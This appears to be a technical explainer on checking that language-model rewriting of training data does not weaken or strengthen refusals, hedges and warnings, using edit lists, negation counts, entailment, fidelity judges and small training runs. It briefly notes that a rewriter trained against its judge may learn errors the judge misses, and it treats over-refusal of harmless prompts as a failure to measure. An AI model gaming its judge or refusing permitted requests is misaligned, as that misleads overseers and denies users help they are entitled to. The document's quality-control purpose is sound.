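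Greedy decoding also makes the damage more uniform. If 1,000 similar sentences contain "may reduce", and the rewriting model gives "may reduce" a 38% probability and "reduces" a higher one in each, about 380 would keep the hedge at temperature 1 and none would keep it under greedy decoding. A model trained on the greedy version would have no examples of the hedge in that context.

Lowering the temperature is much better at preventing rare slips than at preventing mistakes the model finds most probable. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, so a token that was one thousandth as likely as the most probable one becomes one millionth as likely. If a rewriter has a 0.1 percent chance of a bad slip at each token, a 200-token reply has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, and the chance grows with length. In translation, the source text largely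 determines the right word, so the most probable token is usually a good choice and random slips probably cause much of the damage. When a model rewrites a hedge, the most probable wording can be the mistake.

A low temperature is reasonable for correcting spelling or formatting and makes a run easier to repeat, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will preserve hedges or refusals. Nobody seems to have tested how temperature affects rewritten refusals, and a model's most likely wording could be "I can't" or something softer. Before choosing a setting, a developer could rewrite the same sample of refusals and hedged replies at two temperatures and compare the results with the originals.

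### Keeping refusals away from the rewriter

The simplest way to preserve refusals is to set those rows aside before the rewriting pass and put them back afterwards. The self-distillation results suggest that this might keep most of the benefits of rewriting.

Rewriting also seems to do less for text that is already good. Zhao and colleagues split a web dataset by quality, edited one part at a time and trained a model with about one billion parameters on each result. Without editing, the model averaged 45.08 on ten benchmarks. Editing only the lower-quality 78.5 percent of the data raised the average to as much as 45.82. Editing only the best 21.5 percent raised it to 45.38 at most, and two of the four editing methods lowered it. These differences are small, and the better part contained less text to improve. But refusals that developers have carefully written or selected are more like the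 better part, so rewriting would probably improve them little.

Phrase searches can miss hedged refusals, so it is better to set aside too many rows than too few. The rows set aside could also include replies with safety warnings, doses or emergency advice.

If the rewriter skips refusals, only the ordinary replies will take on its style. This difference in style might make the trained model refuse more harmless questions, as happened when Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" only in front of refusals. The effect would probably be weaker if the refusals vary in their wording. Nobody seems to have tested whether a difference in style has this effect.

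An ordinary program can fix many formatting problems without a language model. It can use fixed rules to replace curly quotation marks, remove double spaces and repair broken line endings. It makes the same change every time, and the developer can test each rule separately. The rules still need testing on safety text. For example, a rule that deletes web-page tags might remove everything from "<" to ">". It would change "Call a doctor if your temperature is <35°C or >39°C" to "Call a doctor if your temperature is 39°C", removing the advice about low temperatures.

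If part of a reply must stay the same, such as a refusal sentence or a warning, the developer can have a program replace that part with a placeholder before the model rewrites the rest. The program then puts the original words back. It should reject the rewrite if the placeholder is missing or appears more than once.

Locking a passage preserves its words but not its context. The rewriter could put "Some people believe that" before a locked warning, or move a locked refusal to the start of the reply. Kim and Kim's experiments showed how much the position of a refusal statement matters, so the program should also check that the locked text has not moved and the words next to it have not changed.

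### Edits instead of new text

A rewriting model that returns a complete new reply can change any word of the original. If it instead returns a list of edits for an ordinary program to apply, the rest of the text stays unchanged.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Every Example*, introduced this approach for pretraining data under the name ProX. It works in two stages:

1. A small model decides whether to keep or drop each document.
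2. For each section of the documents it keeps, a model chooses to leave the text alone, delete a range of lines, or replace one string of characters with another.

The researchers had Llama 3 models write example commands for a sample of documents, then used these examples to train the small models. A Python program carries out the commands. Models trained on the edited data scored more than 2 percent better on average than models trained on the original data or on data from other selection methods.

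Bi and colleagues compared ProX with full rewrites and with their own method, RefineX, which allows only deletions. The table shows how many words each method added that were not in the original, and how often a text with a quality score of 4 out of 5 received a lower automatic score after the edit.

| Method | New words per 1,000 tokens | Good texts that got worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full rewrite, with an instruction only to delete | 5.5 to 19.3 | 3.6% |
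| ProX edits | 0.01 to 0.32 | 5.6% |
| RefineX deletions | 0 | 4.9% |

Restricting the format almost eliminated new words but did not prevent bad edits. The automatic score may favour the polished style of a full rewrite, which would make the restricted methods look worse. Even so, a few edits can do harm if they remove the wrong words.

Applying only the deletions from a rewrite can also damage text. Bi and colleagues made their training examples by comparing full rewrites with the originals and keeping only the deletions. When they applied those deletions directly, 8.8 percent of the good texts got worse. One likely reason is that a deletion is often part of a larger change. If a rewriter changes "It is not safe" to "It is unsafe", a word-by-word comparison shows that "not" was deleted and "safe" was replaced with "unsafe". Applying only the deletion leaves "It is safe". Bi and colleagues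 compare characters instead of words and filter out doubtful cases, so they may not make this mistake, but Zhao and colleagues criticise deletion-only editing for the same general reason.

The researchers' own system, UltraX, also allows replacements and insertions. Each replacement must specify a line and the exact words to change, and the software discards it if those words could refer to more than one place. Without this check, a command to replace a common word like "not" could change the wrong occurrence and reverse the wrong half of the sentence. Insertions were rarely necessary. Only about 4 percent of the training examples used for the main results included an added line, so a developer cleaning refusals could probably forbid insertions without losing much.

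An edit list is useful for refusals mainly because a program can check each edit before applying it. If the list for one reply replaces "recieve" with "receive" and "can't" with "would rather not", the program could accept the first edit and reject the second because "can't" is a protected word. Other protected words might include "not", "never" and "may", along with all numbers. If the model rewrote the whole reply instead, someone would have to find the changes before checking them.

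A general chat model may not produce good edit lists. Bi and colleagues report that a strong model often produced malformed or incorrect commands when asked to write them directly, so they started from full rewrites instead. A malformed command does little harm if the software skips it and keeps the original text. An incorrect command in the right format is more serious because the software will carry it out.

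Researchers designed these methods to remove adverts, menus and broken code from web pages rather than to clean assistant replies, and judged them mainly by general benchmarks. Bi and colleagues deliberately leave spelling mistakes alone because these tend to cancel out across a huge pretraining dataset. That argument is weaker for a few hundred refusals, where one repeated mistake could make up a noticeable share of the data.

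### Running a single pass

Each extra pass can weaken a hedge further. In one of the repeated paraphrases that Belem and colleagues collected, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) first became "may be present" and later "are present". Comparing each version only with the one before it could miss this, because each change looks small.

Laban and colleagues also found that damage to work documents built up over repeated edits. If a dataset needs both formatting repairs and a change of style, it is safer to do both in one pass where possible. If a rewrite fails a check, the next attempt should start from the original text. Using several models in turn is not a safe workaround, since the rephrasing chains with three models drifted fastest.

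### A prompt for refusal rows

Some refusals will still need repairs that fixed rules can't make. The following prompt combines the instructions that researchers have tested with others that address known risks:

> Find spelling and formatting errors in the reply below. Return a list of edits, each with the exact text to replace and its replacement. If there are no errors, return an empty list. Preserve the reply's meaning and degree of certainty. Do not add, omit or change any details. Do not reword or move any refusal, reason, warning or offer of help. Do not add an apology or a comment of your own. The reply is text to correct, so do not respond to it.

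Nobody has tested this prompt as a whole. The evidence for its parts varies a good deal:

| Instruction | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Return a list of edits | Good for preventing new words in web text, using models trained to write edits |
| Return an empty list if there are no errors | Indirect: for the best web text, Zhao and colleagues got their highest score from an editor trained mostly to leave text alone |
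| Preserve the meaning | Tested by Belem and colleagues, with a small effect on paraphrases that raised certainty (26.7 to 25.8 percent) |
| Do not add, omit or modify any details | Helped in translation, as part of a longer prompt |
| Preserve the degree of certainty | Best supported for hedges, but only in combination with other instructions |
| Do not reword or move refusals, reasons, warnings or offers | No test of the instruction, though changes to refusals and reasons affect the trained model |
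| Do not add an apology or a comment | Weak: forbidding personal comments recovered 474 of 4,103 failed rewrites of hateful posts |
| Do not respond to the reply | No test |

The instructions specific to refusals therefore have the least evidence behind them. Software can enforce some of them without relying on the model. It can reject any edit inside a refusal or warning unless the edit corrects a word on a fixed list of misspellings, and any edit that adds a sentence. The model would then only suggest edits, and a suggestion to soften a refusal would not reach the dataset.

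## Checks on the rewritten data

No prompt will prevent every bad rewrite, so developers should compare the rewritten data with the originals before training on it. Simple checks can cover every row but detect only crude changes. Human reviewers and training runs can detect subtler changes, but they cost more and can miss rare errors.

As a running example, suppose a dataset has 100,000 rows, of which 4,000 are refusals. The rewriter has made 60 of the refusals weaker and 20 stronger. The developer doesn't know this and has to find out.

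### Length and edit distance

The quickest check divides the rewrite's length by the original's and flags any row outside set limits, such as 0.8 and 1.25. This catches rewrites that broke off halfway and long answers that the rewriter replaced with a short apology. It would also catch the ibuprofen answer, which went from 20 words to 7 when it lost its warning. But if the same 13-word warning disappeared from a 300-word reply, the ratio would be 0.96 and the row would pass.

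A length check on rewritten text needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes SynPro, a system that trains a small language model to rewrite web text for pretraining. One of its rules rejects a rephrased text more than 1.25 times as long as the original. This stops the model from adding long passages of its own, but a rewrite that only deletes a warning would pass because the rule has no lower limit.

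Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Most rows in a cleaning pass should need few edits, so a high value shows that the rewriter replaced much of the text. However, edit distance doesn't measure how important a change is. Changing "can't" to "can" reverses the meaning by removing two characters, while replacing every curly quotation mark in a long reply may harmlessly change dozens, so a strict limit could accept the first edit and reject the second.

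### Counts of negations, hedges and numbers

A program can also count the negations, hedges, refusal phrases and numbers in both versions and flag any row where the counts differ. It has to compare row by row, because opposite changes would cancel out in the dataset's total.

Comparing both versions also makes phrase searches better at finding softened refusals, because it shows that a row used to contain "I can't help" and no longer does. Even so, counts give both false alarms and misses, as these invented examples show:

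| Original | Rewrite | Same meaning? | Result of the count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It is not safe." | "It is unsafe." | Yes | Flagged for a lost negation |
| "This may cause drowsiness." | "This causes drowsiness." | No | Flagged for a lost hedge |
| "Take 2 tablets every 6 hours." | "Take 6 tablets every 2 hours." | No | Passed |
| "The benefits do not outweigh the risks." | "The risks do not outweigh the benefits." | No | Passed |

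A grammar parser can find negations more reliably than a list of words. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) comes with a tool that uses a parser to add or remove negations. The tool focuses on negated verbs, as in "I have never been to Paris", so a checker built the same way would probably miss the negative meaning of "unsafe" or "I decline".

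A rewrite can lose numbers and names even when it otherwise stays close to its source. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) applied several simple checks to 91,953 rewrites of scientific abstracts by 23 model versions. The rewrites' embeddings were close to those of the originals, but some numerals and capitalised terms were missing, and the number missing varied by model version. The study measured the share of the original's numerals that reappeared in the rewrite. This doesn't detect numbers the model invented, so a developer should also check that every number in the rewrite appears in the original.

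### Embedding similarity and BERTScore

Embedding similarity compares one list of numbers for each text. BERTScore compares the texts token by token, using vectors from BERT, an older language model, that depend on each token's context. If the original's tokens have vectors $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and the rewrite's have $b_1, \dots, b_n$, all scaled to length 1, it matches every token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the results:

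$$R=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j a_i\cdot b_j \qquad P=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i a_i\cdot b_j \qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Because the score is an average over tokens, a single added word barely changes it. Suppose a rewriter inserts "not" into a 19-token sentence, the best match for "not" scores 0.5 and every other token scores 0.98. Then $R$ is 0.98, $P$ is 0.956 and the final score is about 0.97. In a 200-token reply, the same insertion would lower the score by about 0.001.

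Embedding models have the same weakness. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Nine embedding models scored the paraphrase's similarity to the original at 0.82 to 0.95 and the negation's at 0.93 to 0.97. Eight rated the negation as closer to the original, and the ninth rated the two equally. For this sentence, no similarity threshold could accept the paraphrase and reject the negation.

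The problem affected other sentences too. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated as very similar and added a negated version of one sentence to each pair. On average, the models rated the true paraphrase as closer than the negated version in only 77 percent of cases. A cleaning pass would usually change fewer words than these paraphrases did, so a developer could set a higher similarity threshold, but inserting one "not" is also a very small change and might still pass.

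Training a measure to detect negation doesn't make it detect wrong doses. Anschütz and colleagues fine-tuned two measures, an embedding model and BLEURT, on pairs of sentences that were either paraphrases or negations. BLEURT is a model trained to predict how people would rate a text against a reference. The table gives both measures' sensitivity to different errors in a benchmark of machine translations, with higher numbers meaning greater sensitivity.

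| Error | Embedding model | After negation training | BLEURT | After negation training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated text | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.64 |
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Changed number | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Misspelling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

Even after the extra training, both measures were more sensitive to a misspelling than to a changed number. A threshold strict enough to catch a wrong dose would therefore also reject many corrected typos.

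SynPro requires a rephrased text to have a BERTScore of at least 0.65. Its rewrites averaged 0.75 on a sample of 1,000 documents, compared with 0.68 for the untrained rewriter and 0.52 for one trained without any reward for faithfulness. Yu and Xiong also measured similarity with a separate embedding model. SynPro's rewrites averaged 0.94, which they take as confirmation that the meaning survived. This result suggests that the rewriter had not just learned to exploit BERTScore. But embedding models are often insensitive to negation too, so agreement between the two measures is weak evidence that the rewrites preserved every negation.

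### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A faithful rewrite and its original should each follow from the other. The table gives the correct answers for some simple cases, though a real model might get them wrong.

| Change | Rewrite follows from original? | Original follows from rewrite? |
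| --- | --- | --- |
| "is not safe" becomes "is unsafe" | Yes | Yes |
| "may reduce pain" becomes "reduces pain" | No | Yes |
| The rewriter adds a claim | No | Yes |
| The rewriter deletes a claim | Yes | No |

A developer can test both whether the rewrite follows from the original and whether the original follows from the rewrite. The first test alone would miss deleted caveats. For long replies, the developer can split each version into sentences and test whether each sentence follows from the whole of the other version, which makes a single lost sentence less likely to go unnoticed.

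Entailment works best for factual statements, but refusals and warnings often take other forms. "Do not take it with warfarin" is an instruction, so it isn't strictly true or false. "I can't help with that" and "I'd rather not help with that" differ in firmness, which an entailment model wouldn't necessarily measure. Older models also handled negation poorly in entailment tasks. Cao cites a benchmark on which BERT and two similar models still did poorly after extra training on negated pairs.

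Developers already use entailment models to filter synthetic data. *A Survey of Data Synthesis Approaches* (2024) describes one that kept characters' personas consistent in generated dialogues. Nobody seems to have published a test of two-way entailment on rewritten refusals.

### Trained faithfulness judges

A developer can also train a model to recognise unfaithful rewrites. SynPro does this for its reformatting step, which turns a web page into a format such as question and answer. This step changes the wording too much for BERTScore to be useful, so Yu and Xiong had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label 10,000 examples and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, on the labels to act as a judge. The judge was 95 percent accurate on validation data. They trained the rewriter with a reward for outputs that the judge classified as faithful.

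According to this judge, 96.1 percent of SynPro's reformatted texts were faithful, compared with 34.8 percent before Yu and Xiong trained the rewriter. Most of the untrained rewriter's failures were answers that were wrong or unsupported by the source. When they trained the rewriter without the faithfulness reward, only 55 percent of its outputs were faithful.

These numbers are uncertain because the same judge both trained and graded the rewriter, and training can teach a rewriter to make mistakes that its judge overlooks. The judge's error rate of about 5 percent is also larger than the 3.9 percent of texts it rejected, so the true rate of faithful texts could be somewhat higher or lower than 96.1 percent.

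Yu and Xiong therefore added a check that had played no part in training. They used another model to extract named entities, such as people and places, from the reformatted texts and measured recall against the originals. Recall was above 80 percent for 76 percent of SynPro's texts and 62 percent of the untrained rewriter's. This supports the claim that faithfulness improved, although the gap is much smaller than in the judge's ratings. The two checks measure different things, and a text can include all the right names but make false statements about them.

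The reward for faithfulness also improved the models trained on the data. In a test with models of 400 million parameters, removing it lowered average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 50.3 to 48.5 percent. The benchmarks covered common sense, language and general knowledge, so they don't measure whether the rewriting preserved warnings or refusals.

SynPro's definition of faithfulness would be too loose for a cleaning pass. A reformatted text counts as faithful if it has a question on the right topic and a correct answer, even if it leaves out most of the page. For example, a question about the dose of ibuprofen, answered with "400 mg, with food", could pass even if the text omitted the page's warning about warfarin.

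### Paired fidelity judges

A fidelity judge compares each rewrite with its original and scores whether it kept the meaning. Large developers already use similar checks. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, describes rephrasing knowledge-rich text for pretraining and comparing each rephrased passage with its source for "semantic alignment". The report calls this an initial quality control step but doesn't give the method, the threshold or the share of passages that failed.

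There is some indirect evidence that the facts in that data survived. The Kimi team trained an early version of the model on the same text, either repeated ten times or rephrased ten times, and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8 percent with repetition and 28.9 percent with rephrasing. This is a good sign for facts, but a model could answer such questions correctly even if rephrasing had removed every caveat from its training data. The team lists factual accuracy, hallucination and unintended toxicity among the remaining challenges.

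The certainty judge of Belem and colleagues is a good model for a more careful check. It compares pairs of texts blind and in both orders. The researchers chose to compare pairs because scoring each text separately could miss small changes. When they tested older classifiers that score texts separately, the scores were so uniformly high that they barely separated moderately certain texts from very certain ones.

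Counting a pair as a tie when the two runs disagree is reasonable in a study of average rates, and a further analysis by Belem and colleagues suggested that most such pairs were ties. But a developer deciding whether to train on a rewritten refusal can easily keep the original instead whenever the runs disagree.

The judge should also come from a different company than the rewriter, if possible, because a model may miss changes it would have made itself. Weidener and colleagues followed a similar rule when they graded refusals, excluding every judge made by a company whose models were in the test.

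Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when real changes are rare. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 95 percent, meaning that it flags 95 percent of altered refusals, and a specificity of 98 percent, meaning that it passes 98 percent of unaltered ones. In the running example, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered refusals | 76 | 4 | 80 |
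| Unaltered refusals | 78 | 3,842 | 3,920 |
| Total | 154 | 3,846 | 4,000 |

About half of the 154 flags would be wrong. Running the same judge on the other 96,000 rows would raise up to about 1,900 more false alarms. But with a false alarm, the developer only loses a harmless edit, while a miss puts an altered refusal into the training data.

The developer needs to measure these error rates on their own data. One way is to weaken or strengthen some refusals by hand, mix them with refusals that have only had typos corrected, and run the judge on all of them. The set of harmless edits should be large. With 100 of them, a judge with 98 percent specificity would raise about two false alarms and one with 95 percent about five, a difference that could easily be chance. With the 3,920 unaltered refusals, the counts would be about 78 and 196.

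### Relabelling and direction of change

A fidelity judge can find suspicious rows, but the developer also needs to know whether the changes mostly strengthen or mostly weaken refusals. They can label the refusal strength of each original and its rewrite, then count how many rows have each pair of labels. The counts below are invented for the running example and use three levels from the ladder of Weidener and colleagues.

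| Original | Rewrite: direct refusal | Rewrite: indirect refusal | Rewrite: partial compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct refusal | 2,950 | 45 | 5 |
| Indirect refusal | 20 | 970 | 10 |

Rewriting weakened 60 refusals, shown in the table cells with 45, 5 and 10, and strengthened 20, shown at the lower left. Totals alone would not show most of these changes. Direct refusals fell by only 1 percent, from 3,000 to 2,970, because the 20 strengthened refusals partly offset the losses.

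McNemar's test shows whether an imbalance like this could be chance. It ignores the unchanged rows and compares the number that became weaker, $b$, with the number that became stronger, $c$:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(60-20)^2}{60+20}=20$$

If weakening and strengthening were equally likely, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time and reach 20 less than once in 100,000 datasets. The rewriter is therefore biased towards weaker refusals. A split of 40 and 40 would give a statistic of zero even though there were 80 changes, so a developer should look at the number of changes as well as the test.

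Labelling errors can easily outnumber the 80 real changes. A labeller that is right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would wrongly report a change in about 370 of the unaltered refusals. If those errors are also mostly in one direction, perhaps because the labeller rates politely worded refusals as weaker, McNemar's test will show a bias that doesn't exist. It is safer to have people confirm the changes before running the test.

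Tie-breaking rules can also hide a change. If softened refusals caused more disagreement than firm ones, settling ties with the most restrictive label would make some softened refusals look as firm as they were before the rewrite. Weidener and colleagues also flagged replies with low agreement for human review, which is a better way to settle ties when comparing two versions.

### Why a higher safety score is the wrong test

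An older approach keeps a rewrite only if it is safer than the original. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of open models, used this rule in a technique called safety context distillation:

1. The developers put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a harmful prompt, and the model wrote a new answer.
2. A safety reward model, which scores how safe a reply is, compared the new answer with the original one.
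3. If the new answer scored higher, the model trained on it without the instruction. Otherwise, the original stayed.

Writing $s(x, y)$ for the safety score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the rule keeps the new answer $y'$ only if

$$s(x, y') > s(x, y)$$

When the original answer was good, the safety instruction sometimes made the new one vague and full of generic concerns. Meta's rule limited this damage by comparing the scores. A one-sided rule also suited the technique, which was meant to change answers to make them safer. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a more recent method that also puts safety instructions in front of harmful requests.

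In a cleaning pass, the same rule could make refusals stronger even if the rewriter had no such tendency. Suppose the reward model gives stronger refusals higher scores. In the running example, the rule would reject the 60 weaker refusals and keep the 20 stronger ones. McNemar's statistic would again be 20, this time because all 20 remaining changes make a refusal stronger.

A safety reward model may well give higher scores to firmer refusals because of how developers train it. Meta's annotators wrote prompts that might provoke unsafe behaviour, compared several replies and picked the safest. A separate reward model scored helpfulness. A flat refusal contains nothing dangerous, so it can score well on safety even if it doesn't help the user, and the paper reports safe replies with high safety scores and low helpfulness scores. However, Meta's guidelines also encouraged explanations of the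 risks and further information where possible, so its safety model didn't necessarily give blunt refusals higher scores. The paper doesn't measure whether the rule made refusals stronger.

*Distilled Self-Critique of LLMs with Synthetic Data* (2023) shows how much a check on rewritten data can change the trained model. The researchers had a model criticise and revise its own replies, then trained it on the revisions. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.65 for safety without a safety check on the revisions and 0.90 with one. But they tested only harmful prompts, so a model that had learned to refuse too much would also have scored well.

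For a cleaning pass, a two-sided limit makes more sense:

$$|s(x, y') - s(x, y)| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in score that the developer will accept, so the check rejects any rewrite whose score rises or falls by more than $\varepsilon$. It can still miss a rewrite that is firmer than the original but loses a safety warning, if the two changes cancel out in the score.

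### Human review

A random sample of the whole dataset is a poor way to find altered refusals. In the running example, only 0.08 percent of the rows contain one. The chance that a random audit of 500 rows finds none is

$$(1-0.0008)^{500}\approx 0.67$$

The reviewers would therefore find nothing wrong in about two audits out of three. If they instead read 500 of the 4,000 refusals, which is the same amount of work, they should find about ten altered ones, and the chance of finding none would be well below one in 10,000.

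The reviewers should select refusals from the original data. Searching the rewritten data would miss any row where the rewriter had turned a refusal into an answer, which is the most serious kind of change. The reviewers should separately check rows that became refusals during rewriting, because some of these may be apologies from the rewriter.

Ten altered refusals are enough to show a problem but too few to show whether the rewriting tends to weaken or strengthen refusals. Even if eight were weaker and two stronger, McNemar's statistic would be 3.6, just short of the usual threshold. To find out, the developer would need to draw a larger sample or have people read the 154 refusals that the fidelity judge flagged.

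Reading the flagged rows doesn't reveal what the judge missed. Four altered refusals would still be among the 3,846 rows that passed, and a random sample of 300 of those rows would contain none of the four about 72 percent of the time. Finding no errors in the sample would give 95 percent confidence only that the error rate was below about 1 percent, which would still allow up to about 38 altered refusals.

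In the study of rewritten abstracts, two raters independently examined 80 rewrites, one by GPT-5 and one by Llama 4 Maverick for each of 40 papers. The researchers used this small review to describe the kinds of changes that recurred, and said explicitly that they did not use it to estimate how often rewrites by the 23 model versions changed the substance.

People also disagree about subtle changes, as the annotators who judged certainty did, so the developer should decide before the review starts whether, for example, an added apology counts as a change and whether "won't" is firmer than "can't". The reviewers should see the two versions side by side in random order, without knowing which came from the rewriter. Highlighting the differences would make a missing "not" much easier to notice.

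### A small training run

Comparing rows can't detect every effect on the trained model. A judge may correctly accept every paraphrase, but the wording can still pass on a trait of the rewriter, as happened with the preference for dolphins despite a strict 0.95 filter. A stock opening may look harmless in each refusal but make the model refuse too often if every refusal starts with it.

To look for such effects, a developer can fine-tune two copies of the same small model, one on the original data and the other on the rewritten data, using the same training settings. The developer can then compare how often each copy complies with harmful requests and with harmless ones.

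The harmless prompts should look alarming, because ordinary questions rarely cause false refusals. When Meta's researchers used more safety data for *Llama 2*, the model still falsely refused only about one in 2,000 ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack". A test with a few hundred ordinary questions would probably have found no false refusals.

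Small test sets can still miss moderate changes. XSTest has 250 safe prompts. Assuming independent samples, if two models each answer about 70 percent of the prompts, a gap of up to 8 points between them could be due to chance. The test would probably detect the 21-point change that Kim and Kim found after moving a refusal statement, but it might easily miss the effect of 80 altered refusals among 4,000. Training is also partly random, so the developer should train several models on each dataset and measure how much models trained on the same data differ.

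A clean result applies only to the topics in the test and to models similar to the one the developer trained. If a fidelity judge or reviewer has found a damaged row, the developer should fix it even after a clean result, because the fix takes almost no work.

### Keeping the original and a record

When a rewrite fails a check, the developer should keep the original. Some failures will be false alarms, but a refusal with a typo is usually better training data than one whose meaning may have changed. If the original is too damaged to use, a person can repair it or the developer can drop the row. In a transformation pass, the original may be harmful text that the developer wanted to replace, so the developer should normally drop the row if the rewrite fails.

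Keeping the originals where rewrites failed can create a new pattern in the data. If most of the failed rewrites are about drugs, refusals about drugs will keep their old style while the rest of the dataset changes. Kim and Kim's experiments with single words showed that a model can learn from such a difference. The developer should therefore count the failures by topic and, if they cluster, restore the originals of all the refusals so that they have the same style.

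The developer should store both versions of every row, including the rows that pass, along with:

- the rewriter's name and exact version
- the full prompt, the temperature and any other sampling settings
- the result of each check
- which version the model trained on

The exact model version matters because, in the study of abstracts, different versions lost different shares of the numerals and names. Storing the rewritten text matters because a second run may produce different wording, and companies withdraw old models. If a developer keeps both the original and rewritten text and later finds that the trained model refuses harmless questions about medicines, they can look up every changed refusal on that subject, restore the originals and train again.
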